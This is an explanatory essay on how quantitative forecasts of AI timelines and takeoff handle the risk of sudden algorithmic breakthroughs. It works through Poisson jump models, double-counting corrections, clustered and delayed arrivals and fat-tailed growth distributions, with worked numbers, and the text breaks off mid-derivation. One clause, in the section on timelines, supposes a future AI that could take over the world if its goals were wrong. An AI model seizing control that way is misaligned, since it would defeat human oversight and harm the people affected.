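# Breakthrough risk in quantitative forecasts of AI software progress

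## What the forecasts calculate and what a smooth trend leaves out

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how quickly they will improve after that. The quantitative ones mostly extend trends. A forecaster measures how fast computing power and software have been improving, carries those rates forward, and finds the date when the total passes a threshold. Breakthrough risk is the chance that a rare, large advance in algorithms happens before that date and makes the extended trend wrong. People usually have an early arrival in mind, but uncertainty about breakthroughs can also mean a later date, possibly by decades, because some milestones may need an idea that nobody has had yet.

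### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline forecast gives a date for a milestone or, better, a probability for each possible date. Forecasters choose very different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used an "Automated Coder" in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), prefers a later threshold, when AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. If one forecaster's median is 2032 and another's is 2038, they may therefore not disagree, because the dates may refer to different milestones.

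A takeoff forecast estimates the time between two milestones. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation would already be well under way. The AI Futures Project instead measures from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

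### How growth becomes a distribution of dates

Both kinds of forecast use the same basic calculation. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. If it rises tenfold, developers get the same result with a tenth of the compute. Many of these models project effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software efficiency triples in a year while physical compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that physical training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Modellers usually work in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so a yearly tripling becomes a log growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

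These forecasts estimate how long AI progress will take by dividing the required increase in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, by the increase per year. In Davidson's simplest version, AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do a fifth of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude per year, closing that gap takes eight years. A timeline forecast uses the same calculation but measures the gap from today's systems.

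Nobody knows the distance or the speed precisely, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input, draw one value from each, calculate the resulting date, and repeat this thousands of times. The 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth of the runs have reached the milestone, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which half have. The early tail is the probability that a milestone comes much sooner than the median date, and the late tail is the probability that it comes much later. In Davidson's fuller model, where AI speeds up its own development, the 10th percentile for takeoff was 0.8 years, the median 2.9 and the 90th percentile 12.5, counting only runs that reached full automation by 2100.

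Every run of a forecast follows the equations that the modeller wrote, so a large number of runs is not necessarily a thorough search of the possibilities. If those equations describe a smooth curve, ten thousand runs will produce ten thousand smooth curves of varying steepness, none of them with a jump. For example, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) represents better algorithms as a constant exponential multiplier on model size and training data, so a year of research gives the same proportional gain whenever it happens. This is a sensible way to measure an average rate. Projecting that rate into the future gives a smooth-trend forecast, which extends past growth at a steady or steadily changing rate and has no separate term for jumps.

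A smooth trend can still be fast. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve can become nearly vertical without a break. Davidson's model speeds up in this way as AI takes over research tasks, but it assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort and that developers achieve this by scaling up the current approach. Davidson lists the lack of discontinuities as a limitation of the model and adjusted the final probabilities by eye to allow for them.

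### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

The word covers several different events, and each would enter a forecast in a different place.

The simplest is a step in the level of efficiency. Somebody finds a better architecture or training recipe that makes every unit of compute go further by a fixed factor from then on. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls these factors compute multipliers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He reports that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and every once in a while 10×. A natural way to measure such a step, from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is to count the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Against a trend of 3× a year, a 1.2× gain is worth two months, a doubling seven or eight months, and a tenfold gain 2.1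 years. Growth then continues at its old rate, so a tenfold gain brings every later milestone forward by the same 2.1 years.

The trend consists of small multipliers, so an impressive advance may not be a breakthrough. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at a much lower reported training cost. Amodei calculated that if costs fall about 4× a year, and DeepSeek's model was about 2× behind on the scaling curve, the ordinary trend already implied a model eight times cheaper than the American ones of a year before. His inputs call for some caution, because he competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls on chips to China, but the method is sound. Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the stated trend it is compared with, and stating that trend takes judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*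 generally treats the earlier rate of progress as either linear or exponential, and a gain far above a linear trend may be exactly what an exponential trend predicts.

"Breakthrough" can also mean a lasting change in the growth rate, also called a regime change. If the trend goes from 3× a year to 6×, then after one year the level is twice what the old trend would have given, compared with ten times for a one-off tenfold step. The faster trend overtakes that step after 3.3 years, and after ten years it is about a thousand times ahead of the old trend. One-off steps therefore matter more for near milestones than for forecasts decades ahead, where a change in growth rate has the larger effect.

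Past data do not cleanly separate steady research progress from the growing effect of a single invention. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), gives a hypothetical in which the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM design in 2018 and nobody improved an algorithm afterwards. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times bigger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A standard measurement would then show a further tenfold gain spread over seven years. An analyst would probably read this as steady research progress, even though it came from one old invention whose advantage grew as companies bought more chips.

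A new method can also make a previously unreachable capability possible. The efficiency multiplier is not much use in this case, because there may be no realistic amount of compute with which the old method would have achieved the same result. Byrnes lists training from human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and handling images as well as text among the changes that do not really count as efficiency. Davidson's framework, by contrast, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough even with the algorithms of 2020, and that all later progress only reduces the amount needed.

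If that assumption fails, the date depends on how long it takes someone to find the missing idea, and the growth rate of efficiency hardly matters. This is one reason forecasts can have long late tails. In an earlier review of timeline models, Epoch AI found that those based on broad historical base rates put much more probability on dates centuries away than those that extrapolate compute and algorithms. The reviewers thought these late dates most likely correspond to futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

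One event can fit all three descriptions. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, are a good case:

- As a step, they brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).
- As a change of rate, they drove the acceleration that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in three of four capability measures.
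- As a new method, they opened a second kind of training to scale up, at a stage when spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, as Amodei put it.

A modeller has to choose among these descriptions before writing any equations, and the choice is not obvious. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes, which would treat a new method as a regime change.

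### Why a small tail can matter more than the median

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a much larger loss if powerful AI arrived within three years. At a 5% chance of that, the precaution pays for itself if the loss exceeds $20 million. At a 0.7% chance, the loss has to exceed about $143 million. This calculation doesn't use the median date, so a government could have good reason to take the precaution under one forecast and reject it under another with the same median.

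Ord compares the position to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor shouldn't plan as if the volcano will stay quiet just because experts also find that credible. A single year is a particularly poor summary when the distribution is lopsided. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, and "four years" would have been a fair report of it, but Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years.

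The late tail also matters for planning, because founding a research field or training a generation of specialists is worthwhile only if there is time. Ord worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival to betting on one. Decisions that depend on either tail are difficult because forecasters have the least data there, and the modeller's choice of curve can determine whether the estimated chance is 1% or 5%.

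In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using a report by the evaluation group METR, that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so the surprise does not by itself prove the distribution wrong. Still, the forecasters looked for faults in the model and moved their forecast dates much earlier. The acceleration came from AI doing research work and did not require a sudden algorithmic discovery, so it is a reason to take the early tails of forecasts seriously but only weak evidence about jumps.

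### A baseline example

The effect of a breakthrough term is easiest to see against a fixed baseline. The following one is an illustration with invented round numbers. A milestone needs 1,000 times today's software efficiency, and efficiency grows 3× a year. Physical compute plays no part. With constant growth, the time to the milestone is

T = ln 1000 / ln 3 = 6.91 / 1.10 ≈ 6.3 years.

To make the growth rate uncertain, we can give the yearly log growth rate, g, a lognormal distribution with a median of ln 3 and a log standard deviation of 0.3. The logarithm of g is then normally distributed, so g is always positive and is as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it. About 80% of draws correspond to efficiency gains between 2.1× and 5.0× a year. A forecaster who used this distribution would be more confident than Epoch AI, whose best guess for the real rate is about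 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

For the milestone to arrive within three years, g must be at least 6.91 / 3 = 2.30, which means a tenfold gain every year. That is 2.10 times the median rate. The logarithm of 2.10 is 0.74, and dividing by 0.3 gives 2.47 standard deviations above the mean of the normal distribution. About 0.7% of the probability lies beyond that point.

The milestone takes longer than ten years only if g is below 6.91 / 10 = 0.69, which is roughly a doubling each year. This threshold is 0.63 times the median rate. The logarithm of 0.63 is −0.46, which puts the threshold 1.55 standard deviations below the median on a log scale, so the probability is about 6%.

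| Milestone reached within | Yearly efficiency gain required | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10× | 0.7% |
| 4 years | 5.6× | 7% |
| 5 years | 4.0× | 22% |
| 6.3 years | 3.0× | 50% |
| 8 years | 2.4× | 79% |
| 10 years | 2.0× | 94% |

The distribution is symmetrical when measured in ratios to the median. The late tail looks fatter than the early one because three years is less than half the median time, while ten years is only about 1.6 times as long.

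Each run in this calculation draws g once and keeps it fixed, so the spread represents uncertainty about the steady rate. If each run drew a new, independent g every year, fast and slow years would largely cancel out, and the chance of finishing within three years would drop below 1 in 10,000.

So the 0.7% consists entirely of scenarios where efficiency grows at least tenfold a year for three years. Efficiency could also reach the same level by the same date if three ordinary years at 3× multiplied it by 27 and a single jump at any point along the way multiplied it by another 37. The baseline assigns this path zero probability.

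## Breakthroughs as random arrivals: the Poisson jump model

To give that path a probability, a forecaster has to decide how often jumps happen and how big they are. The simplest assumption is that they arrive at random at a constant average rate, the arrival rate λ, and that one jump has no influence on the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Log efficiency t years from now, measured from today's level, is then

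X(t) = g t + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

The first term is the smooth trend from the baseline. N(t) is the number of jumps by year t, and each J is the logarithm of one jump's factor, so a 30× jump adds ln 30, or 3.40. AI reaches the milestone when X(t) passes ln 1000, or 6.91. The sum of the jumps is a compound Poisson process, meaning the number of jumps is random and their sizes may be too.

The chance of exactly n jumps in t years is

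P(N(t) = n) = e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!

Suppose λ is 0.1 per year, or one breakthrough a decade on average, a rate some forecasters use. Over three years λt is 0.3, which gives a 74.1% chance of no jump, 22.2% of exactly one and 3.7% of two or more. Even though the average is one a decade, 36.8% of decades would pass without a breakthrough.

For a known g, the mean and variance of log efficiency are

E[X(t)] = g t + λt E[J]

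Var[X(t)] = λt E[J²]

Because of the square in the second formula, rare, large jumps add more variance than frequent, small ones that contribute the same average growth. A 30× jump once a decade and a 1.4× gain every year each add 0.34 a year to average log growth, but the rare jump contributes ten times as much variance. A forecast can therefore include a steady supply of small gains in its trend with little harm, but it can't treat a few large jumps the same way.

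Uncertainty about g adds t² Var(g) to the variance. This term grows with the square of time, while the jump term grows only in proportion to time, so jumps matter most over short horizons. With the baseline's spread for g, the jumps contribute a variance of about 3.5 after three years, and uncertainty about g contributes about 1.1. The two contributions are equal after roughly nine years.

### Origins in finance and technology adoption

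Economists built this model for stock prices. Real price series had far too many extreme changes to fit the usual theory of option pricing, which assumed that prices move continuously. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, split price changes into two parts. Ordinary trading produces small continuous movements, while important news about a company arrives as a Poisson process and multiplies the price by a random factor. The logarithm of the price is then a smooth part plus a sum of jumps, as above, except that Merton's smooth part also fluctuates randomly. Merton notes that S. James Press had used similar dynamics in 1967.

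The idea entered the study of technology through the question of whether a firm should buy the machine available now or wait for a better one. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, studied a firm that can't reverse its choice and doesn't know when the next improvement will come or how large it will be. Hagspiel (2011), in *Flexibility in Technology Choice*, describes a version by Kuno Huisman in which the efficiency of the best available technology rises by a fixed amount u with probability λdt in each short interval dt, and otherwise stays the same. *Strategic Technology Adoption under Technological Uncertainty* includes both drift and jumps of random size, which is closer to what an AI forecast needs.

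These models add breakthroughs to other progress, so milestones that depend on a missing idea need a different model. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which models how households save when they expect very powerful AI, assumes that the technology arrives only after n technical breakthroughs. Each month is a trial that may produce one, and both the chance of success and n are uncertain. If the milestone in the baseline example needed just one breakthrough at λ = 0.1, the chance of waiting more than ten years would be at least about 37%, however fast the smooth trend was.

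### Adding jumps to the baseline

In the simplest version, the forecaster keeps the 3× trend unchanged and adds 30× jumps at a rate of 0.1 a year. To find the chance of reaching the milestone within three years, we calculate how much growth the smooth trend must supply for each possible number of jumps. After one jump, the remaining factor is 1000/30, or about 33, so the trend must supply 3.2× a year, which is only slightly above its median. Two jumps multiply efficiency by 900, so almost any trend is enough.

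| Jumps in 3 years | Chance | Smooth gain needed per year | Chance the 3× trend is enough | Chance a 2.1× trend is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 10× | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| One | 22.2% | 3.2× | 42% | 7.5% |
| Two or more | 3.7% | 1.04× or less | about 100% | about 100% |

Multiplying the second column by the fourth gives 0.5% from runs without a jump, 9.3% from runs with one and 3.7% from the rest. The total is just under 13.5%, compared with 0.7% in the baseline. (The last column belongs to a corrected version of the model, explained below.)

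This is a large increase, but part of it is a mistake. The forecaster meant only to express more uncertainty, but the jumps also add 0.34 a year to average log growth, which raises the average from 3× a year to 4.2×. As a result, the median wait falls from 6.3 years to 5.0, and the chance of waiting more than ten years drops from 6% to about 2%.

### Compensation

The error is double counting. Suppose analysts measured the 3× trend over 20 years in which two 30× breakthroughs happened. Total log growth was 22.0, of which the two jumps supplied 6.8. The ordinary improvements therefore supplied 15.2, or 0.76 a year, a growth factor of 2.1×. Anyone who projects 3× a year and then adds future breakthroughs has included the past ones in the trend and their successors in the jump term. Compensation means lowering the smooth part by the average contribution of the jumps:

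median smooth rate = ln 3 − λ ln 30 = 1.10 − 0.34 = 0.76

Merton's equation has a correction of this kind. It reduces the stock's drift by λk, where k is the average percentage change in a jump, so that adding jumps leaves the expected return unchanged. Copying it literally would be a bad idea here. A 30× jump is a gain of 29 times the starting level, so λk would be 2.9 a year, and efficiency would have to fall by more than 80% a year between breakthroughs. Merton's correction preserves the expected level, which depends mostly on a few lucky runs when jumps are this large. A milestone forecast estimates when log efficiency crosses a line, so it makes more sense to hold average log growth fixed.

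The last column of the table shows the results with the slower trend. Runs with no jump now contribute almost nothing to the three-year figure, runs with one jump contribute 1.7%, and runs with two or more still contribute 3.7%. The total of 5.4% is less than half of the uncompensated figure but still about eight times the baseline.

At ten years, 36.8% of runs have had no jump and have only the 2.1× trend. Of these, 38% have not reached the milestone, which is 13.9% of all runs. Another 0.2% of all runs have not reached it despite one jump, because their trend was unusually slow. The chance of waiting more than ten years is therefore 14%, up from 6%.

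| Forecast | Within 3 years | Median | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth baseline | 0.7% | 6.3 years | 6% |
| Jumps, no compensation | 13% | 5.0 years | 2% |
| Jumps with compensation | 5% | 6.5 years | 14% |

Both tails grow because compensation makes part of the average progress depend on random breakthroughs. A run without a breakthrough takes about 9.1 years at the median smooth rate. With one breakthrough in the first few years it takes 4.6, and with two it finishes almost as soon as the second arrives. The smooth baseline gave every run the average amount of breakthrough progress, spread evenly over time. In the jump model some runs get more than the average and others get none, while the middle of the distribution hardly moves.

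How much to subtract depends on whether a jump occurred during the period that produced the trend. If the analysts' data covered only a few years and no jump occurred in them, then 3× is already the smooth rate and the uncompensated model is right. At λ = 0.1, about three-quarters of three-year windows contain no jump. If a short window does contain a jump, the measured trend is faster than the long-run average, and the full correction may be too small. Merton describes a similar problem for people who sell options and hedge as if prices were continuous. They earn a little extra in quiet periods, which looks like skill, and then take a large loss when a jump comes.

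The tail probabilities also depend on how the subtraction is done. The figures above come from lowering the median of g while keeping its log standard deviation at 0.3, which narrows the absolute spread of growth rates. Subtracting 0.34 from every draw of g keeps the absolute spread and raises the two tails from 5% and 14% to 7% and 18%. Neither method is obviously better, so differences of a percentage point or two between jump models don't mean much.

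### Changing one assumption at a time

The compensated model still assumes that all jumps are equally large and independent, that λ never changes, and that each jump takes effect at once. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI, so the next table changes them one by one. Every row lowers the smooth trend by the average historical contribution of the jumps.

| Assumption | Within 3 years | More than 10 years |
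|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30× jumps, constant λ of 0.1 | 5.4% | 14% |
| Fixed 10× jumps | 3.2% | 9% |
| Random jump sizes with the same average logarithm | 8.4% | 18% |
| λ is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal chance | 6.6% | 19% |
| Each jump triggers half a further jump on average | 6.7% | 23% |
| λ doubles every three years from now | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Each jump takes two years to have its effect | 1.2% | 17% |

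### Jump sizes

Breakthroughs probably vary in size rather than all being worth exactly 30×. One way to model this is to draw the logarithm of each jump from an exponential distribution, which makes small jumps common and large ones rare. If the average logarithm stays at 3.40, half of all jumps are smaller than 11×, but 13% are larger than 1000×, enough to reach the milestone on their own. The chance of reaching it within three years rises to 8.4%. The late tail also grows, because the breakthrough in a run may now be minor, and the median moves later, to 7.2 years.

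Similarly, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in a related model, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, that for a given average finishing time, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. Fixed jumps therefore give a conservatively low estimate of how wide the tails could be. Randomising the sizes requires care, however, because most of the extra probability of early dates comes from very large jumps, for which data are scarcest.

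### Independent or clustered arrivals

In a Poisson process, the chance of a breakthrough doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If λ is 0.1, the chance of a breakthrough next year is about 10% whether the last one was a month ago or 30 years ago. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) describes this as a common assumption in the economics of investing in new technology. It makes the equations much easier, which may be a large part of its appeal.

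Data on technical records suggest that the Poisson model's assumption of independent arrivals is wrong, at least for small advances. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied sequences of attempts to beat the best known result in nine datasets, from superconductors to Formula 1. The AI dataset covered 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In all nine, the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. If records were independent, the variance in their number should be no larger than the mean. Instead, it grew roughly with the square of the mean, so some tasks had many records while others in the same field had few.

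These data are only indirect evidence about whether 30× jumps cluster, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Yin and Wang measure waiting time in attempts rather than years, and they count every new record, however small. They attribute the bursts mostly to incremental refinements made after somebody has changed the best known solution. In AI, that would correspond to a run of small improvements after a new architecture, rather than to a second new architecture.

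Calendar data are weaker still. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components to track the best specifications on sale each year. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. In a detailed sample of 29 capabilities, 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year, which looks like progress by jumps. To test the timing, they randomly shuffled the dates of advances in a wider set of 204 capabilities. In one of four tests, the gaps between advances differed clearly from the shuffled ones. When they shuffled only within eight-year blocks, which allows the underlying rate to drift slowly, none of the four results met the stricter threshold needed when running several tests. With only 109 complete gaps, these results don't rule out clustering.

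Clusters can arise in two ways, and each needs a different model. In the first, all the jumps share one unknown rate. Perhaps AI breakthroughs come every five or six years (λ = 0.18), or perhaps every 50 (λ = 0.02). If the two rates are equally likely, the average is still 0.1, but runs have several jumps or none more often than if the rate were known to be 0.1. The chance of two or more jumps within three years rises from 3.7% to 5.2%, and the chance of none in ten years rises from 37% to 49%. A long wait is then evidence for the lower rate, which produces the pattern that Yin and Wang found. Any estimate of λ rests on few events, so this uncertainty is hard to avoid.

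The second way is self-excitation, where one breakthrough makes others more likely for a while by attracting researchers or supplying a new tool. In the table, each jump immediately triggers an average of 0.5 more, so unprompted jumps must occur at 0.05 a year to keep the long-run average at 0.1. Because the jumps cluster, 61% of runs now go ten years without one, which produces the largest late tail in the table, 23%.

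The two explanations imply different responses to a recent breakthrough. Under a shared unknown rate, the breakthrough should permanently raise a forecaster's estimate of λ, though usually by a modest amount. Under self-excitation, it should raise the rate itself a lot at first, but the effect should fade. The table assumes no recent breakthrough, so a forecaster who believes in self-excitation and thinks one happened last year should use an early figure higher than 6.7%.

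### An arrival rate that changes

We have no strong reason to expect λ to stay constant while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grow. Economists often let λ depend on research effort, as in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021), where a firm's innovations arrive as a Poisson process whose rate depends on how much research it does. If λ follows a known path over time, the formulas above still work once we replace λt with the expected number of jumps up to year t.

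If λ doubles every three years from 0.1, that total is 0.43 over the next three years and 3.9 over ten. The early tail grows to 9.2%, and the late tail practically disappears because only 2% of runs now reach year ten without a breakthrough. No other change in the table makes the early tail fatter and the late tail thinner. The median falls to 5.1 years, so a rising λ removes the neutrality that compensation was meant to provide. Using a rising λ amounts to claiming that progress will speed up, which needs its own evidence.

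More effort doesn't necessarily produce more breakthroughs, since ideas may get harder to find. If research effort doubles every three years but the effort needed for each breakthrough doubles too, λ stays constant. λ may also depend on who can see the best work. In one series of programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions as when they couldn't. If leading AI companies publish less than they used to, λ could fall even while research budgets rise.

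Hagspiel considers an arrival rate that could rise or fall after a period without arrivals. Buyers of a product that a company updates every year increasingly expect a new version as the months pass. In a technology approaching a physical limit, however, a long gap may mean that the improvements have run out. An AI forecaster looking at a decade without a breakthrough would have to decide which of these is the better comparison, and the gap alone is little evidence for either.

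The most important case for AI is a feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research, so the next idea comes sooner. Li and colleagues assume that improvements arrive at a rate proportional to current software capability raised to a power, and they illustrate the model with a power of 0.39. With that value, a single 30× jump would multiply the rate of further breakthroughs by about 3.8. The value assumes AI has fully automated AI research, so it would be far too high for a period when people still do an important part of the work.

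Their model also provides a check on the argument about tails. They vary only the size of each improvement and hold the initial average log growth fixed, which is equivalent to compensation. They then calculate the time until capability becomes infinite in the equations, a mathematical endpoint and not a real milestone. When each idea improves capability by 1%, 90% of runs finish between 15.5 and 17.9 months. When each idea is a tenfold gain, the range is 6.9 to 57 months, and the chance of finishing within a year rises from practically zero to 20%. The mean also rises, from 16.7 to 25.2 months, mostly because a run can wait a long time for its first big idea. Li and colleagues say that these are illustrations and that the size of an "idea" has no direct empirical counterpart.

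### Delays between discovery and effect

The model so far assumes that each breakthrough multiplies efficiency on the day it arrives, but real breakthroughs take longer to have their full effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several reasons. Some algorithmic innovations show their full benefit only at large scale, so small experiments can miss them, and engineers have to make a new method work with existing hardware and software. The report concludes that overcoming AI's current limits could take many years if it requires a major conceptual breakthrough.

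Even a short delay removes most of the early tail. If a jump takes two years to have its effect, only jumps in the first year can help meet a three-year deadline, so the expected number of useful jumps falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The chance of exactly one is 9.0%, and the slower trend is then enough in 7.5% of cases, which contributes 0.7%. The chance of two or more is 0.5%. Runs without a jump add a tiny amount, and the total is 1.2%, not far above the smooth baseline's 0.7%. A one-year delay gives 3%. An effect that builds up gradually over two years would give a result between those for a two-year delay and no delay.

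Delay has a much smaller effect on the late tail, which rises from 14% to 17%. Delay also weakens feedback. Li and colleagues show that in a version of their model where new capability takes a fixed time to reach the research workforce, growth never becomes infinite, no matter how short the delay. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months.

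The drop to 1.2% also assumes that no breakthrough is already on its way. If jumps arrived at the same rate in the past, some discoveries from the last two years may not have had their effect yet. A forecaster with no information about them should expect effects to arrive at 0.1 a year, which returns the three-year chance to 5.4%. If one 30× advance is known to exist and will take effect within the three years, the chance is about 16%. A delay therefore reduces the early tail only to the extent that a forecaster can check what laboratories have already discovered, and outsiders usually can't.

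## Fat-tailed growth rates and mixtures of regimes

A jump model needs a rate and a size for breakthroughs, which outsiders can rarely predict or even count afterwards. Forecasters can avoid choosing either by putting all of their uncertainty into the growth rate, g. Software efficiency might grow much faster or slower than 3× a year for reasons nobody can name in advance, and a sufficiently wide distribution for g covers those cases, including breakthroughs. But a distribution can be wide in several ways, and these affect different parts of the forecast.

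### From growth rate to arrival date

The baseline calculation works for any distribution of growth rates. If L is the required log growth (6.91 in the example) and g stays fixed within a run, then T = L/g and

P(T ≤ t) = P(g ≥ L/t)

Very early dates therefore come from the upper tail of the growth rate, and very late dates come from growth rates close to zero. Taking logarithms gives ln T = ln L − ln g. In the baseline, ln g is normally distributed, so ln T is too, with the same standard deviation of 0.3.

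Replacing the lognormal with a normal distribution changes both tails, even when the spread in the middle is about the same. Suppose g is normal with a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The median arrival time stays at 6.3 years, but the chance of arrival within three years falls from 0.7% to 0.01%. The chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 6% to 11%, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years rises from about one in ten million to 0.4%.

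Most of that last change comes from dividing by a growth rate that might be almost zero. A normal curve gives some probability to such rates, and they imply enormous waits. The same problem is well known in climate economics. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman, 2011) considers the standard formula for how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The formula divides by 1 − f, where f measures feedback, so a little uncertainty about whether f is close to 1 gives the warming a tail so fat that its variance is infinite. Similarly, if the growth rate g has any probability density at zero, the chance of waiting longer than t years eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so the average wait is infinite. The median is still finite, which is one reason to report medians and percentiles for AI dates rather than means.

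### Doubling times and growth rates

Many forecasters think in doubling times instead of growth rates. At 3× a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. A thousandfold gain takes almost exactly ten doublings, so the time to reach it is about ten times the doubling time, and a long upper tail on the doubling time becomes a long tail of late dates. Early dates require doubling times close to zero, at most 3.6 months for arrival within three years and 1.2 months for arrival within one. Fattening the upper tail does not make such short doubling times more likely.

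A forecast can change a lot depending on whether the doubling time or the growth rate has the fat upper tail, as an example with deliberately extreme distributions shows. If the doubling time follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard curve with a fat upper tail, with a shape parameter of 3 and a median of 7.6 months, the chance of waiting more than 30 years is 1.9% and the chance of arrival within one year is less than one in 100,000. If the growth rate instead follows an inverse-gamma distribution with the same shape parameter and a median of ln 3, the one-year chance rises to 0.9% and the 30-year chance falls to 0.03%. Both versions have the same median date, and a forecaster could describe either as "fat-tailed uncertainty about the speed of progress".

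Putting the fat tail on the logarithm of the growth rate, g, avoids having to choose between growth rate and doubling time. The log of the doubling time is a constant minus the log of g, so if one has a symmetric fat-tailed distribution, the other does too, and both ends of the forecast get longer. This suits a forecaster who worries equally about missing a breakthrough and missing a slowdown. A forecaster who thinks surprises are more likely in one direction needs a skewed distribution and a reason for the skew.

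### How an unknown variance produces a Student-t

The usual symmetric choice is the Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal curve with fatter tails. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how fat the tails are. The distribution is nearly normal when ν is large, but at ν = 3 extreme values are far more likely than under a normal distribution.

The Student-t has a natural origin in forecasting. The baseline assumed that ln g has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, but nobody knows that figure. A forecaster would have to estimate it from past variation in growth rates, and a few observations might happen to lie close together by luck. If ln g is normal for any given variance σ², the honest forecast averages over the variances that the data leave possible:

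p(x) = ∫ N(x; μ, σ²) p(σ²) dσ²

Here x is a possible value of ln g, μ is its median and N is the normal density. Statistical theory supplies p(σ²) when the evidence is a small sample from a normal curve: σ² is distributed as νs² divided by a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, where s is a scale estimated from the data. The integral then has an exact solution,

p(x) ∝ [1 + (x − μ)² / (νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

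which is a Student-t. A normal density falls exponentially in the square of the distance from the centre, while this one falls only as a power of the distance. With both the mean and the variance unknown, n observations leave n − 1 degrees of freedom, so ν = 3 corresponds to having learned the spread from four past growth rates. That isn't absurdly few for AI.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, turns this into a general argument about rare disasters. We have observed too few extreme events to estimate precisely the parameters that govern them, and averaging over the remaining uncertainty fattens the tails of the forecast. The probability of an extreme event then depends heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs. The argument applies fairly well to AI, but it only implies that the tails should be fatter than those of a normal curve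 with a known variance, and it gives no figure for a three-year forecast.

For the baseline with ν = 3 and s = 0.3, arrival within three years requires a growth rate 2.47 scale units above the median. The probability of that is 0.7% under a normal curve and 4.5% under the Student-t. The probability of waiting more than ten years rises from 6% to 11%. Part of each increase comes from this Student-t being slightly wider in the middle. A normal curve with the same middle half would give 1.5% for arrival within three years and 9% for waiting more than ten, so the fat tail accounts for most of the increase in the probability of early arrival and a smaller share of the increase for late arrival.

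### How well such forecasts have worked for other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the same distribution for technology costs and then tested it on a large collection of old forecasts. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

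K² (τ + τ²/m)

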